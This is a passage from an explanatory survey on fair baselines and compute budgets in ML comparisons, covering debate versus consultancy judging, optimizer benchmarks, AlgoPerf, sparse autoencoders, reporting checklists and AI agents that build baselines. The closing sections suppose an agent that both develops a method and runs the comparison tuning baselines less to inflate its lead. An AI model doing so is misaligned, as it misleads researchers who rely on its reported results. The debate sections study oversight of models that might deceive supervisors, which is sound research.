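| Consultancy | Three arguments for one answer | 3 |
| Debate | Six arguments, three for each answer | 24 |

The debaters wrote 24 arguments because they wrote four drafts of each argument they submitted and chose the most persuasive. Removing this step did not substantially reduce the judges' accuracy, so the extra drafts probably do not explain debate's results.

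Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. On reading tasks where only the debaters saw the article, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering directly, though every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On tasks without hidden information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate as a judge.

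The results differ when the strong model chooses which answer to defend. On the reading tasks, it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right just as often but would miss every error. Judges noticed wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they were somewhat less accurate in debate when the choice was right. Catching errors may matter more than average accuracy when training a model not to deceive its supervisor.

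Double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments for both answers, is a closer match to debate. The judge gets similar material, but the two sides can't respond to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that an earlier study found double consultancy to be the strongest of its baselines.

Later studies also found that the benefit depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares each judge's accuracy before and after reading a debate. In one setup, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. A judge might also improve by thinking about the question again, so the fairest baseline is a second answer with the same number of tokens and no debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*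 (2026) has the two strong models settle their differences step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was 2.8 to 3.7 points worse for stronger ones.

### Preference training, self-critique and extra classifier passes

Best-of-n can make a model safer without changing its weights, if the scorer ranks harmless answers higher. Preference training uses similar ratings to change the weights, so it uses most of its extra compute before the model is deployed. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating ten million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request, so it uses more extra compute than training after about 670,000 requests. Both methods should also use the same preference labels, and the comparison should include best-of-n applied to the trained model, since a developer can combine them.

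In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its answer and revises it. This has often been a poor use of compute on reasoning tasks. Wunderlich and colleagues found that repeated self-refinement scored below a single step-by-step answer. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), reports a more favourable case, in which a small reasoning model scored 85% alone, 87% with self-correction and 90% with debate on difficult general-knowledge questions. Debate used 21,472 tokens per question and a single answer used 1,473, so the matched baseline would have been a vote of about 14 samples. For safety, a model that rewrites its harmful answers should be compared with one that draws several answers and keeps the least harmful, using the same written rules.

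Extra classifier passes need a similar test. A team that runs a safety classifier three times on each request and averages the scores should compare this with a single pass of a classifier about three times as large, with thresholds set so that both have the same false alarm rate. If the activations are available, the comparison should also include probes, since they take so little compute to run.

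### Plotting cost against accuracy

A comparison at one budget can miss the budget at which a method is useful. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost for agents that solve programming problems. They ran each agent five times on 164 problems and recorded the average accuracy and the total cost in dollars. They also plotted accuracy against running time.

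Their Pareto frontier includes mixtures of agents. Suppose one agent solves 80% of problems for $1 and another solves 90% for $5. Choosing between them at random for each problem gives 85% for an average of $3. A new agent that solves 83% for $3 is therefore a poor choice, even though neither existing agent beats it on both accuracy and cost.

Some agent evaluations now routinely report cost. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records accuracy and cost for every run, and the most expensive run was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of its nine benchmarks. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots research agents against both dollars per question and time. Automatically designed groups of agents show why reporting cost matters. Jwalapuram and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) that seven of 14 such designs were essentially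 self-consistency under another name, and that four of those seven did worse than plain self-consistency. Some designs cost more than ten times as much.

Which systems look efficient can depend on whether researchers measure tokens, dollars or time. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks by token count but only one by dollar cost, because its tokens were expensive. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used almost twice as many tokens as groups, yet the groups' tasks took the longest to finish. The two had different tasks, so this does not show that groups use fewer tokens, but it does show that a run can use fewer tokens and still take longer.

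## Which budget should be held equal?

No single budget makes every comparison fair, because people want to know different things about a method. Someone with a fixed amount of compute needs a comparison that includes the compute used for tuning. Finding out how good a method can get requires tuning every method until more trials stop helping. Researchers also compare methods at their documented defaults, or let each method's advocates tune it. Which method performs best often depends on which of these standards is used.

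### Equal trials or equal compute

Suppose that one run of a new method costs three times as much as one run of the baseline. A random trial of the baseline is equally likely to score anywhere from 60 to 80, so the expected best of n trials is

80 − 20/(n + 1)

The new method's scores range from 60.4 to 80.4, so with the same number of trials its expected best is 0.4 higher.

| Standard | Baseline trials | New method's trials | Baseline's best | New method's best |
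|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | 20 | 20 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Equal total compute | 60 | 20 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Tuning until the curve flattens | Very many | Very many | 80.0 | 80.4 |

The new method beats the baseline when each gets 20 trials, loses when both get the same total compute, and wins again when compute is unlimited.

Giving each method the same number of trials is an easy rule to apply and check, and it works well if runs use about the same compute. But it doesn't account for the quality of the search space. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), Dahl, Schneider and colleagues tuned AdamW in two search spaces, one inside the other. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 25 in the narrow space and 4,000 in the broad one. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better results on all eight tasks. For one image classifier, the median error was 23.3% with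 the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one.

*DeepOBS* (2019), a suite of test problems for optimizers, calls for equal computational budgets for tuning, particularly when methods have different numbers of hyperparameters. This suits a user who has to start from nothing. The main objection is that tuning is often a one-time cost. If tuning costs T and each later use costs c, the average cost over N uses is

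T/N + c

Someone who needs a steering vector once should count all the compute used to tune it, while a company that runs one probe on a billion requests can almost ignore the tuning compute. Matching total compute also doesn't determine how the baseline should divide its compute between trials. In the example, the baseline could run 20 trials that each train three times as long, instead of 60 short ones.

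### Tuning until the curve flattens

With enough trials, the number of hyperparameters a method has and the width of its search space matter much less, so giving each method enough trials is the best standard for comparing methods at their best. This takes a lot of compute, though, and nobody can be sure that a search has found the best settings. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue et al., 2019) describes a partial check.

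Some optimizers contain others as special cases. SGD with momentum adds a multiple γ of the previous step to each new one, so setting γ to zero gives plain SGD. Adam with a very large ε behaves like SGD with momentum, as in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues. Its update to the weights θ shows why:

θ ← θ − α · m/(√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is an average of recent gradients and v is an average of their squares. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is about ε for every weight. Choosing α = εη then gives a step of about ηm, which is SGD with momentum, apart from a rescaled learning rate and a correction early in training.

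If optimizer A can imitate every setting of optimizer B, their lowest achievable losses must satisfy

min L_A ≤ min L_B

Fully tuned Adam can therefore never do worse than fully tuned momentum on the measure used for tuning. If Adam does worse in an experiment by more than chance would explain, the search missed settings that would have let it at least match momentum.

Two earlier comparisons, which tuned little besides the learning rate, had found that Adam did worse than simpler optimizers. Choi and colleagues reproduced part of each and then widened the hyperparameter search. For an image classifier, tuning ε along with momentum removed Adam's disadvantage, as Cooper and colleagues also found later. For a language model trained on *War and Peace*, plain SGD had narrowly beaten both Adam and momentum, but with all the hyperparameters tuned, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD last.

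Their searches used only 10 to 100 trials, so containment predicted the ranking even at realistic budgets. But they chose the search spaces separately for each task after an initial round of experiments, and they admit this effort is hard to quantify. Like Wen and colleagues, they argue against treating every optimizer identically. The best values of even a single hyperparameter, ε, spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks and several optimizers.

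The same check works for other methods, such as those used in unlearning. Gradient difference with a retain weight of zero is gradient ascent, so if tuned gradient difference loses to gradient ascent on the score used for tuning, something is probably wrong with the search. The check cannot rank two methods when neither is a special case of the other, as with the adaptive optimizers Adam and RMSProp.

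### Ease of tuning as part of a method's quality

A method that needs a thousand trials to reach its best settings may be useless to someone who can run only ten. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) therefore define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters. They compare tuning curves, so an optimizer gets credit if good settings are easy to find.

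Across nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the option most likely to perform best at each budget. Variants of SGD were about 20% behind with few trials and 10% behind with many. Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned came within 2% or 3% at the largest budgets. It should eventually have caught up, since its search space includes the settings available when only the learning rate is tuned, but the searches ended before it did.

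Teja S and colleagues object that Choi and colleagues chose a search space for each task, which assumes knowledge that a user with a new problem doesn't have. Their own distributions also needed some prior knowledge, which came from large random searches on mostly the same tasks. They kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result and fitted one distribution per hyperparameter for use on all tasks. They did not count the compute for these searches because others can reuse the distributions. A test on entirely new tasks would have been stronger evidence that the distributions transfer.

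The two studies mostly answer different questions. Choi and colleagues measure how well an optimizer can perform after careful tuning, while Teja S and colleagues measure how quickly an automatic search reaches that performance. They count trials instead of hours, but report that their conclusions also hold when they count time.

### Documented defaults

Running every method with its documented defaults takes no tuning compute and gives the researchers few chances to favour one side. It also matches how many people use software. But defaults suit the tasks they were chosen for. An old method's defaults may have been set when models were much smaller, while the inventors of a new method can choose its defaults after seeing the tasks they will test it on.

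Dahl and colleagues measured how much a shared setting can cost. For each setting h, they found the task w on which it did worst compared with the best setting for that task, and then chose the h with the smallest such loss:

Φ = min_h max_w |s(w, h) − s*(w)| / s*(w)

Here s(w, h) is the score with setting h and s*(w) is the best score for the task. Among 100 settings for each of four optimizers, Φ ranged from 0.169 for NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, to 0.239 for SGD with momentum. Even the best shared setting was therefore at least 16.9% worse than a tuned one on some task. The researchers ran each setting only once per task, so lucky runs among the best scores may account for a little of this loss.

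### Letting advocates tune their own methods

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a competitive benchmark that measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target score on fixed hardware. They argue that a competition is better than relying on papers whose authors control both the new method and its baselines. In a competition, people who believe in a method tune it themselves, so they cannot complain that a rival tuned it badly.

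Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. It had two sets of tuning rules:

- External tuning: entrants supplied one search space for all tasks, or a list of five configurations. The organisers ran five trials per task and counted only the time of the fastest successful one. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and took the median.
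- Self-tuning: entrants got a single trial. They could use the same settings everywhere or adjust them during training, but any time spent on tuning counted. The time limit was three times as long.

External tuning is a version of equal trials because it doesn't count the compute used by unsuccessful trials, whereas self-tuning does. The original design allowed 20 external tuning trials per task.

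Distributed Shampoo, a matrix optimizer, won the external contest and was about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned decay of the learning rate, won the self-tuning contest and was about 8% faster than that contest's baseline. It was also about 10% faster than the external baseline on the seven tasks that both methods could complete, although it had one trial and the external baseline had five. Both winners won mainly because they were reliable. Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight main tasks, and no entry reached the target on all eight.

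Letting advocates tune their own methods has drawbacks. Entrants differ in skill and resources, and they can tune as much as they like before submitting. The organisers tried to limit the advantage this gives by also testing entries on altered versions of some tasks. An older method may have no advocate, so it mattered that the organisers tuned strong baselines themselves.

A later round shows that one set of experiments can produce three different winners. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 100 settings of each of four optimizers on nine tasks. The score for a task is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, so higher is faster. These are averages over the tasks:

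| Optimizer | Median setting | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0.427 | 0.786 | 1.279 |
| NAdamW | 0.000 | 0.989 | 1.509 |
| Muon | 0.063 | 0.927 | 1.973 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.000 | 0.583 | 1.403 |

DiLoCo, which wraps a second optimizer around AdamW, did best with five trials or fewer because almost none of its settings failed. NAdamW had the best shared setting, and Muon was fastest when tuned for each task. For runs that had not reached the target, the researchers estimated finishing times from the training curves.

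Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest again. An entry labelled AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a slow average of past gradients to AdamW, came second. This entry phased in the average over 500,000 steps, but none of the tasks lasted much beyond 100,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, and its rank is not evidence for the slow average. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth out of 13.

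### Human effort

Trial counts and compute both leave out what researchers learn while developing a method. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, call this a "familiarity advantage". They point out that the inventors of the Lion optimizer found it better than AdamW, while the inventors of the Sophia optimizer found AdamW slightly better than Lion and Sophia better than both. They suggest familiarity might explain the disagreement but did not measure its effect.

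Researchers who had developed none of the three optimizers tried 365 settings each for Sophia, Lion and AdamW on models with 50 million parameters, then transferred the best settings to models with 2.7 billion. The results were close. Overall, Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion used the fewest GPU hours and AdamW did best on benchmark tasks. Sophia had an extra hyperparameter to tune, so they searched its learning rate less finely to keep the number of settings equal. This may have put Sophia at a disadvantage, because an equal number of trials covers a larger search space less well.

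Recording hours of work would help only a little, since an expert achieves more in an hour than a beginner, as the hand-tuned iALS recommender shows. Dahl and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to quantify the effort of developing a training algorithm. If researchers try a thousand ideas on a few tasks and keep one that works "without much tuning", they have already done the tuning during that search. Dahl and colleagues argue that this hidden effort does no harm if the method also works on new tasks. Testing on tasks that nobody used during development is therefore a better safeguard than equalising hours.

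### Equal compute within a training run

Even a single training run has several possible budgets. Matching the number of steps is simple, but one optimizer can do more work per step than another. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) note in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that some optimizers look several steps ahead in what is counted as one step.

Matching the number of parameters can be just as misleading. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so a model that uses a layer of 10 million weights 12 times does as much computation as one with 12 separate layers and 120 million weights. The Switch Transformer stores many weights but uses only some of them for each token. Dehghani and colleagues found that the ranking of these models and an ordinary transformer reversed when they compared quality against floating-point operations (FLOPs) or speed instead of parameters.

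FLOP counts leave out memory access in training, as they do at inference. They also leave out how much of the work can run in parallel, and they can depend on which operations are counted. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studies language models in which many weights are zero. If 75% are zero, counting only the operations on nonzero weights gives a quarter of the full-sized model's FLOPs. Current hardware often cannot skip the zeros efficiently, so the real saving may be much smaller. At low compute, very sparse models improved faster when only nonzero weights were counted, but models without zeros improved faster when all weights were counted. At higher compute, moderate sparsity was best under both counts.

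Wall-clock time includes all of this, but it also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, splitting Muon's extra calculations among the GPUs raised its benchmark score from 0.383 to 0.423. Better hyperparameters raised it more, from 0.314 to 0.423. Wen and colleagues measured the speedups of optimizers like Muon in tokens, so the hours saved depend on how efficiently the optimizer is implemented.

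To compare times from different machines, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, propose multiplying the number of steps by the time one step takes on a reference machine. They used this measure to test six methods that were supposed to train language models faster. One was layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. These are the scores on a test of following instructions:

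| Training time | Baseline | Layer stacking | Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking helped with short budgets, but its advantage disappeared by 24 hours. Three of the methods, including Sophia, take longer per step. Even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored that extra time, the baseline matched these methods on downstream tasks. The models had at most about 220 million parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

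Their baseline was strong because its learning rate reached its final value just as the training time ran out. Models usually perform best only at the end of this decay. If a new method finishes in 18 hours and researchers compare it with a 24-hour baseline at the 18-hour mark, they measure the baseline before its learning rate has fully decayed. A baseline scheduled for 18 hours might have matched the new method.

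Dahl and colleagues produced an apparent speedup of this kind without changing the optimizer. They trained an image classifier with AdamW for 233,333 steps and again for 186,666, adjusting the decay each time. The median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a smaller difference than the variation between seeds. Someone could therefore present the shorter run as a 20% speedup. The longer run had more steps than it needed, which happens when researchers aim for the best score instead of the shortest time.

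### Costs in sparse-autoencoder comparisons

Designers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face the same choices. In an ordinary SAE, a common penalty keeps few features active but also shrinks their strengths. A Gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, which takes more compute to train. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) made the baseline wider to offset this. According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), compute-matched Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as the baseline for the same reconstruction quality at many places in the models. Human raters found the features of both about equally interpretable.

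Rajamanoharan and colleagues also compared the learned feature directions alone, using an optimisation procedure to choose the feature strengths. On this test, the best baseline SAE had about 99 active features and the best Gated SAE had about 20, and their results were similar. Comparing only SAEs trained with 20 active features would have put the baseline at a disadvantage. Making the baseline wider matched compute, but a fair comparison of the directions also required choosing each design's sparsity separately.

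Widening works as a way to match compute because an SAE's cost is almost proportional to its width. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) estimates the cost of processing one token as

d(F + k)

where d is the length of the activation vector, F is the number of features and k is the number of active ones. With 16,000 features and 64 active, the active features account for only 0.4% of the cost. The paper compares its cheaper encoder with a standard one by FLOPs and also times complete training steps on the same hardware. With 32 active features, its encoder explained 81.4% of the variance in the activations and the standard one 80.9%. With another activation function, JumpReLU, the cheaper encoder did worse, by 79.0% to 81.3%.

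These comparisons leave out the compute needed to find a useful feature. *ESSI* (2026), which uses SAEs to add or remove concepts in generated images, counts the FLOPs each method spends choosing features and strengths for one concept. SAeUron used about 9,000 times as many FLOPs as *ESSI*'s own method, but it removed concepts best. SAeUron might be worth the extra compute for removing one important concept, while *ESSI*'s method would suit someone with thousands of concepts to add or remove. The count excludes training the SAE, since one SAE can be used for many concepts.

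### Which claim each standard supports

| Standard | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Equal trials | With this many trials in these search spaces, A usually does better than B |
| Equal total compute, tuning included | Someone starting from nothing with this much compute should choose A |
| Tuning until the curve flattens | The best version of A that the search could find beats the best version of B |
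| Documented defaults | Someone who won't tune either method should choose A |
| Tuning by advocates | A beats B when motivated experts prepare both under the same rules |

Most researchers who propose a method want to claim that its central idea is better. To support that claim, they should tune both the method and the baseline until more tuning stops improving the results, using small models if necessary. If that takes too much compute, giving both the same total compute is usually safer than giving both the same number of trials, because a method that uses more compute per run then gets fewer runs.

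## What should a paper report about tuning, and what does that cost?

For every method, including baselines, a paper should report the search space, the number of trials, how the authors chose the best trial and on which data, how much compute they used, and where any copied score came from. Few papers do this for their baselines, and the main conference checklists barely cover it. Reporting these details takes little effort, but tuning every baseline can take thousands of GPU hours. There are ways to tune with less compute, and AI agents can now do some of the work.

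### What papers disclose

Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, examined 56 papers from leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. They looked for details of tuning in each paper and its code:

| Detail | Papers that give it for their own model | Papers that give it for the baselines |
|---|---|---|
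| Any discussion of tuning | 41 (73%) | about 22% |
| Ranges searched | 14 (25%) | about 6% |
| Best settings found | 4 (7%) | 0 |

The counts for the papers' own models are out of all 56. For baselines, Mukhtar and colleagues give only percentages, with 78% of papers giving no information about tuning and 94% giving no ranges. These percentages match 44 and 53 of the 56 papers if the researchers rounded down, but they also match 28 and 34 of the 36 papers with working code repositories. Either way, only two or three papers gave search ranges for their baselines.

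The code filled few of these gaps. Of the 36 working repositories, nine contained code for the baselines and five contained code for tuning. Some authors wrote that they had run a grid search, but their repositories contained only one fixed set of values.

Authors may tune their baselines without reporting it. But Mukhtar and colleagues find it surprising when a paper doesn't mention this tuning, because tuning several deep networks on several datasets can take days or weeks, and authors would normally mention that much work. They suspect some authors tuned only their own model.

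More recently, Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 LoRA papers used a fixed learning rate. Their count measures which experiments the papers presented, while the 2024 survey measures how well papers documented their tuning, so the percentages are not comparable. There seems to be no similar survey of papers on steering, probes or unlearning.

### What conferences ask for

The machine learning reproducibility checklist, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues developed for the NeurIPS conference in 2019, asks for the range of hyperparameters considered, the method of choosing among them and the number of runs. Later checklists cover similar ground. The table gives the wording used by NeurIPS in 2026, by ICML in 2024, and in ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when they submit papers on language processing:

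| Checklist | Hyperparameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen, type of optimizer" | "type of compute workers, memory, time of execution" |
| ICML | "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen" | "the amount of compute and the type of resources used" |
| ACL Rolling Review | "hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values" | "the total computational budget (e.g., GPU hours)" |

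None of these questions mentions baselines. An author who tuned a new method with fifty trials and ran the baseline once could describe the fifty trials and answer yes. NeurIPS comes closest in its code guidelines, where it asks for "scripts to reproduce all experimental results for the new proposed method and baselines". But a script can reproduce a badly tuned baseline's score without showing how few settings the author tried.

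The guidelines are stricter about compute. NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example because some experiments failed. ACL Rolling Review asks that the budget cover all experiments, and that authors report searches they stopped early and name the dataset they used to choose the settings. ACL was more precise about the search in the *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference, where it asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the bounds for each hyperparameter. Neither is in the current ACL Rolling Review question. ICML's 2026 author instructions encourage authors to submit code but include no questions about hyperparameters or compute.

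Some specialised checklists do cover how methods are compared. The one printed with *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* asks whether all compared methods had the same evaluation protocol, including the same "available resources". *The NAS Best Practices Checklist* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2021), which covers algorithms that design neural networks, asks whether every method used exactly the same benchmark.

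A benchmark's organisers can also limit tuning. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), which tests models on satellite and other geographic data, allows at most 16 trials per dataset. Entrants must document and explain their search spaces, and the organisers may flag entries that tailor them too closely to individual datasets. This makes it harder to hide extra tuning in the choice of ranges.

There is little evidence on how accurately authors answer the general checklists. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but authors may answer no if they give a reason. Promises of code are easier to check. In the 2024 survey, 41 papers linked to a repository, and five of those repositories were empty or unavailable. Since 2025, ACL conferences have published the completed checklists with accepted papers, so outsiders can compare the answers with the papers. ACL Rolling Review announced the change in *EMNLP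 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

### A filled-in disclosure

A useful disclosure fits in a small table. This one covers four of the methods in the RePS steering study by Wu, Yu and colleagues, for its results on the Gemma-2 models:

| | RePS vector | Vector with the older objective | Difference in means | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | 3 layers × 24 training settings, plus several versions of the loss | 3 layers × 24 training settings | Steering strength | None |
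| Trials | 72, plus those for the versions of the loss | 72 | 14 per concept | 1 prompt per concept |
| Selection rule | Highest steering score | Highest steering score | Highest steering score | None |
| Data for selection | 3 concepts, chosen using RePS | The same 3 concepts | 5 instructions per concept | None |
| Compute for selection | At least 216 trained vectors | 216 trained vectors | 70 answers per concept | None |
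| Source of the score | New run | New run | Copied from AxBench | Almost certainly copied from AxBench |

The 216 vectors come from training one vector for each of the three concepts at each of the 72 settings, and the 70 answers come from testing 14 strengths on five instructions. These counts measure compute only roughly, and GPU hours would be better. A complete record would also list the strengths tried for the trained vectors and the labelled examples each method used.

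Such a table shows which methods had comparable tuning and which scores the researchers copied. The necessary details vary by field. For optimizers, Ranganath recommends also stating the numerical precision, the rules for clipping large gradients and the exact implementation of the update.

*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) discloses most of this for each optimizer it compares. The study trains diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, on text, images and molecules. The researchers tuned each optimizer over a grid of learning rates, weight decays and clipping values, plus settings specific to that optimizer. Each optimizer got 100 trials on two datasets and 50 on the other two, at 20% of the full training length. The researchers then retrained the best configuration at full length with three random seeds and reported the final score instead of the best score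 reached during training.

A paper should report its tuning search as well as its seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* points out that more seeds give a better estimate of how one configuration's results vary, but cannot make up for a search that missed the good configurations.

The data used for selection can also change how much a reader should trust a result. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested methods for making image classifiers work equally well for different groups of people. The selected versions of one method, DFR, did better than plain training for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data. Reporting the validation results without identifying them as such would have made DFR look far more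 reliable than it was.

### What tuning costs

Tan and colleagues used more than 10,000 A100 GPU hours. They searched separately on each dataset for the best optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and method-specific settings. They compared plain training and 13 other methods on seven datasets, so the total comes to about 100 GPU hours for each pair of method and dataset, although it may include tests of ready-made vision-language models. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the whole benchmark would cost $20,000, which many university groups could not spend on one paper.

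By paying for this tuning, Tan and colleagues found that most of the specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned plain training. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed for fairness, did better than plain training for both groups on all seven datasets. They also found that the optimizer, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights mattered most, while batch size, weight decay and network depth had weaker or less consistent effects. Other teams can use these findings to search fewer settings.

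Smaller studies still need a lot of compute. The diffusion study used about 1,400 GPU hours for tuning and final runs together, and the unlearning comparison by Shkabrii and colleagues used about 2,000 on faster GPUs. A rough formula for the total is

C = M · D · (n · f + s) · c

where M is the number of methods, D is the number of datasets, n is the number of trials, f is the length of a trial as a fraction of a full run, s is the number of final runs and c is the cost of one full run. In the diffusion study, 100 trials at 20% length plus three final runs equal at most 23 full runs for each optimizer and dataset. They would equal 103 if every trial ran to the end. The actual figure was lower still, because the search stopped unpromising trials early. *GEO-Bench-2* limits trials instead, and its 16 trials and five final runs equal 21 full runs.

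### Cheaper ways to tune a baseline

Suppose a team compares a new method with nine baselines on one dataset, giving each of the ten methods 50 full-length tuning trials and three final runs. This takes 10 × 53 = 530 runs. If the team keeps only the two most important baselines, it needs 159 runs. If it also shortens the tuning trials to a fifth of their full length, it needs the equivalent of 39 full-length runs, 93% fewer than the original 530.

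The best first step is usually to keep fewer baselines, because two well-tuned baselines are more informative than nine at their defaults. One should be the simple method that people would otherwise use, such as ordinary training or a prompt. The other should be the strongest method from an earlier comparison with fair tuning. The team can still list the other seven, but should mark their scores as copied or untuned and not claim to have beaten them.

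Shorter trials and smaller models reduce the compute needed for tuning. If a model has a tenth of the parameters and trains on a tenth of the data, a run takes about 1% of the compute, so 50 trials use about half the compute of one full run. However, the best settings may change with scale, as they did for the matrix optimizers. A team can check transferred settings with two more full-size runs per method, one at half the learning rate and one at double. If either run does clearly better, the transfer has failed and the method needs more tuning.

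For some methods, other researchers have already done the search and published a list of hyperparameter settings to try. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, for example, provides a list for the optimizer NAdamW that takes only five runs to try. The paper compares the list with other ways of using five runs, including testing five learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 and running an automated search that could use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Authors who use a published list can also disclose their tuning just by naming the list. But few methods have such lists, and a list for an optimizer doesn't help with tuning a prompt.

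A team that cannot tune everything can report results at fixed settings beside its tuned results, as Xenos and colleagues did for their steering method. This extra column shows how much of the new method's lead came from tuning its additional hyperparameters. The fixed settings should come from earlier work or separate tasks, since they may otherwise have already been tuned on the test data.

The team could also invite the baseline's developers to tune it, much as AlgoPerf's entrants tune their own methods. The team could send them the validation data and the trial limit, withhold the test data, and report whether they accepted. This takes little compute but can take weeks. The developers also have their own reason to want a particular result, so they should have the same trial limit as everyone else.

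### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents can already build strong baselines with little compute. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading scientific journals that each proposed a deep-learning method. They gave Claude Opus 5 the training data and asked it for a reasonable baseline. The agent made five independent attempts at each task, writing one script per attempt. Each script could run for up to 30 minutes, without a GPU, internet access or pretrained weights.

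They measured the strength of a baseline as

(baseline − trivial) / (deep-learning method − trivial)

where each term is a score and the trivial predictor might, for example, always give the most common answer. If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the published method 0.90 and the agent's baseline 0.88, the strength is 95%. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. In 12 tasks, the agent's typical attempt matched or beat the published method. The 180 attempts together used at most 90 hours of running time on ordinary processors, not counting the compute for the agent itself.

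These are typical scores, because Ellington and colleagues took the median of the attempts instead of the best. But 23 attempts produced no usable predictions, and the mean strength falls to 79.6% if those count as zero. In the six tasks where the agent recovered less than half the gap, it had to work from raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates instead of tables of features. A weak agent-built baseline is therefore poor evidence that a task needs the published method. The comparison also uses the published scores as reported. The agent's instructions often included the score to beat, and the model may have seen some of the papers or data during training.

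With more compute, mean strength on nine tasks rose only slightly, from 0.88 with a single attempt to 0.96 when the agent could keep improving its script for five hours. This difference was not statistically significant, and the agents in the longer runs could also see more of the published scores. A single attempt already takes little enough compute for a reviewer to run one before accepting a paper.

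Agents can also rerun published experiments. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and falsified or contested at least one in 23%. Some of the falsifications were wrong, and a participant reported on Hugging Face that the same automated judge had marked 405 claims as verified in one report and falsified in another. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) make the agent record evidence for each claim before it can finish. The summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* reports that the agents matched all 158 targets in twelve runs on four papers, but separate runs differed in numerical accuracy. To check whether a baseline was tuned well, an agent would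 also have to search for better settings.

None of these studies measured whether agents tune a proposed method harder than its baselines. Ellington and colleagues asked only for baselines, so their agent had no new method to favour. The risk is greater when an agent develops a method and also runs the comparison, because it can increase the method's lead by tuning the baseline less. Researchers could test for this bias by giving an agent two existing methods, changing only which one the instructions describe as new, and checking whether that changes how many trials each method gets.

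A finished paper may not reveal such a bias. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers. When an automated reviewer was given only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to a leading conference. But after a human assessment and reviews that also covered the agents' files, none of the 117 met the standard of a top conference.

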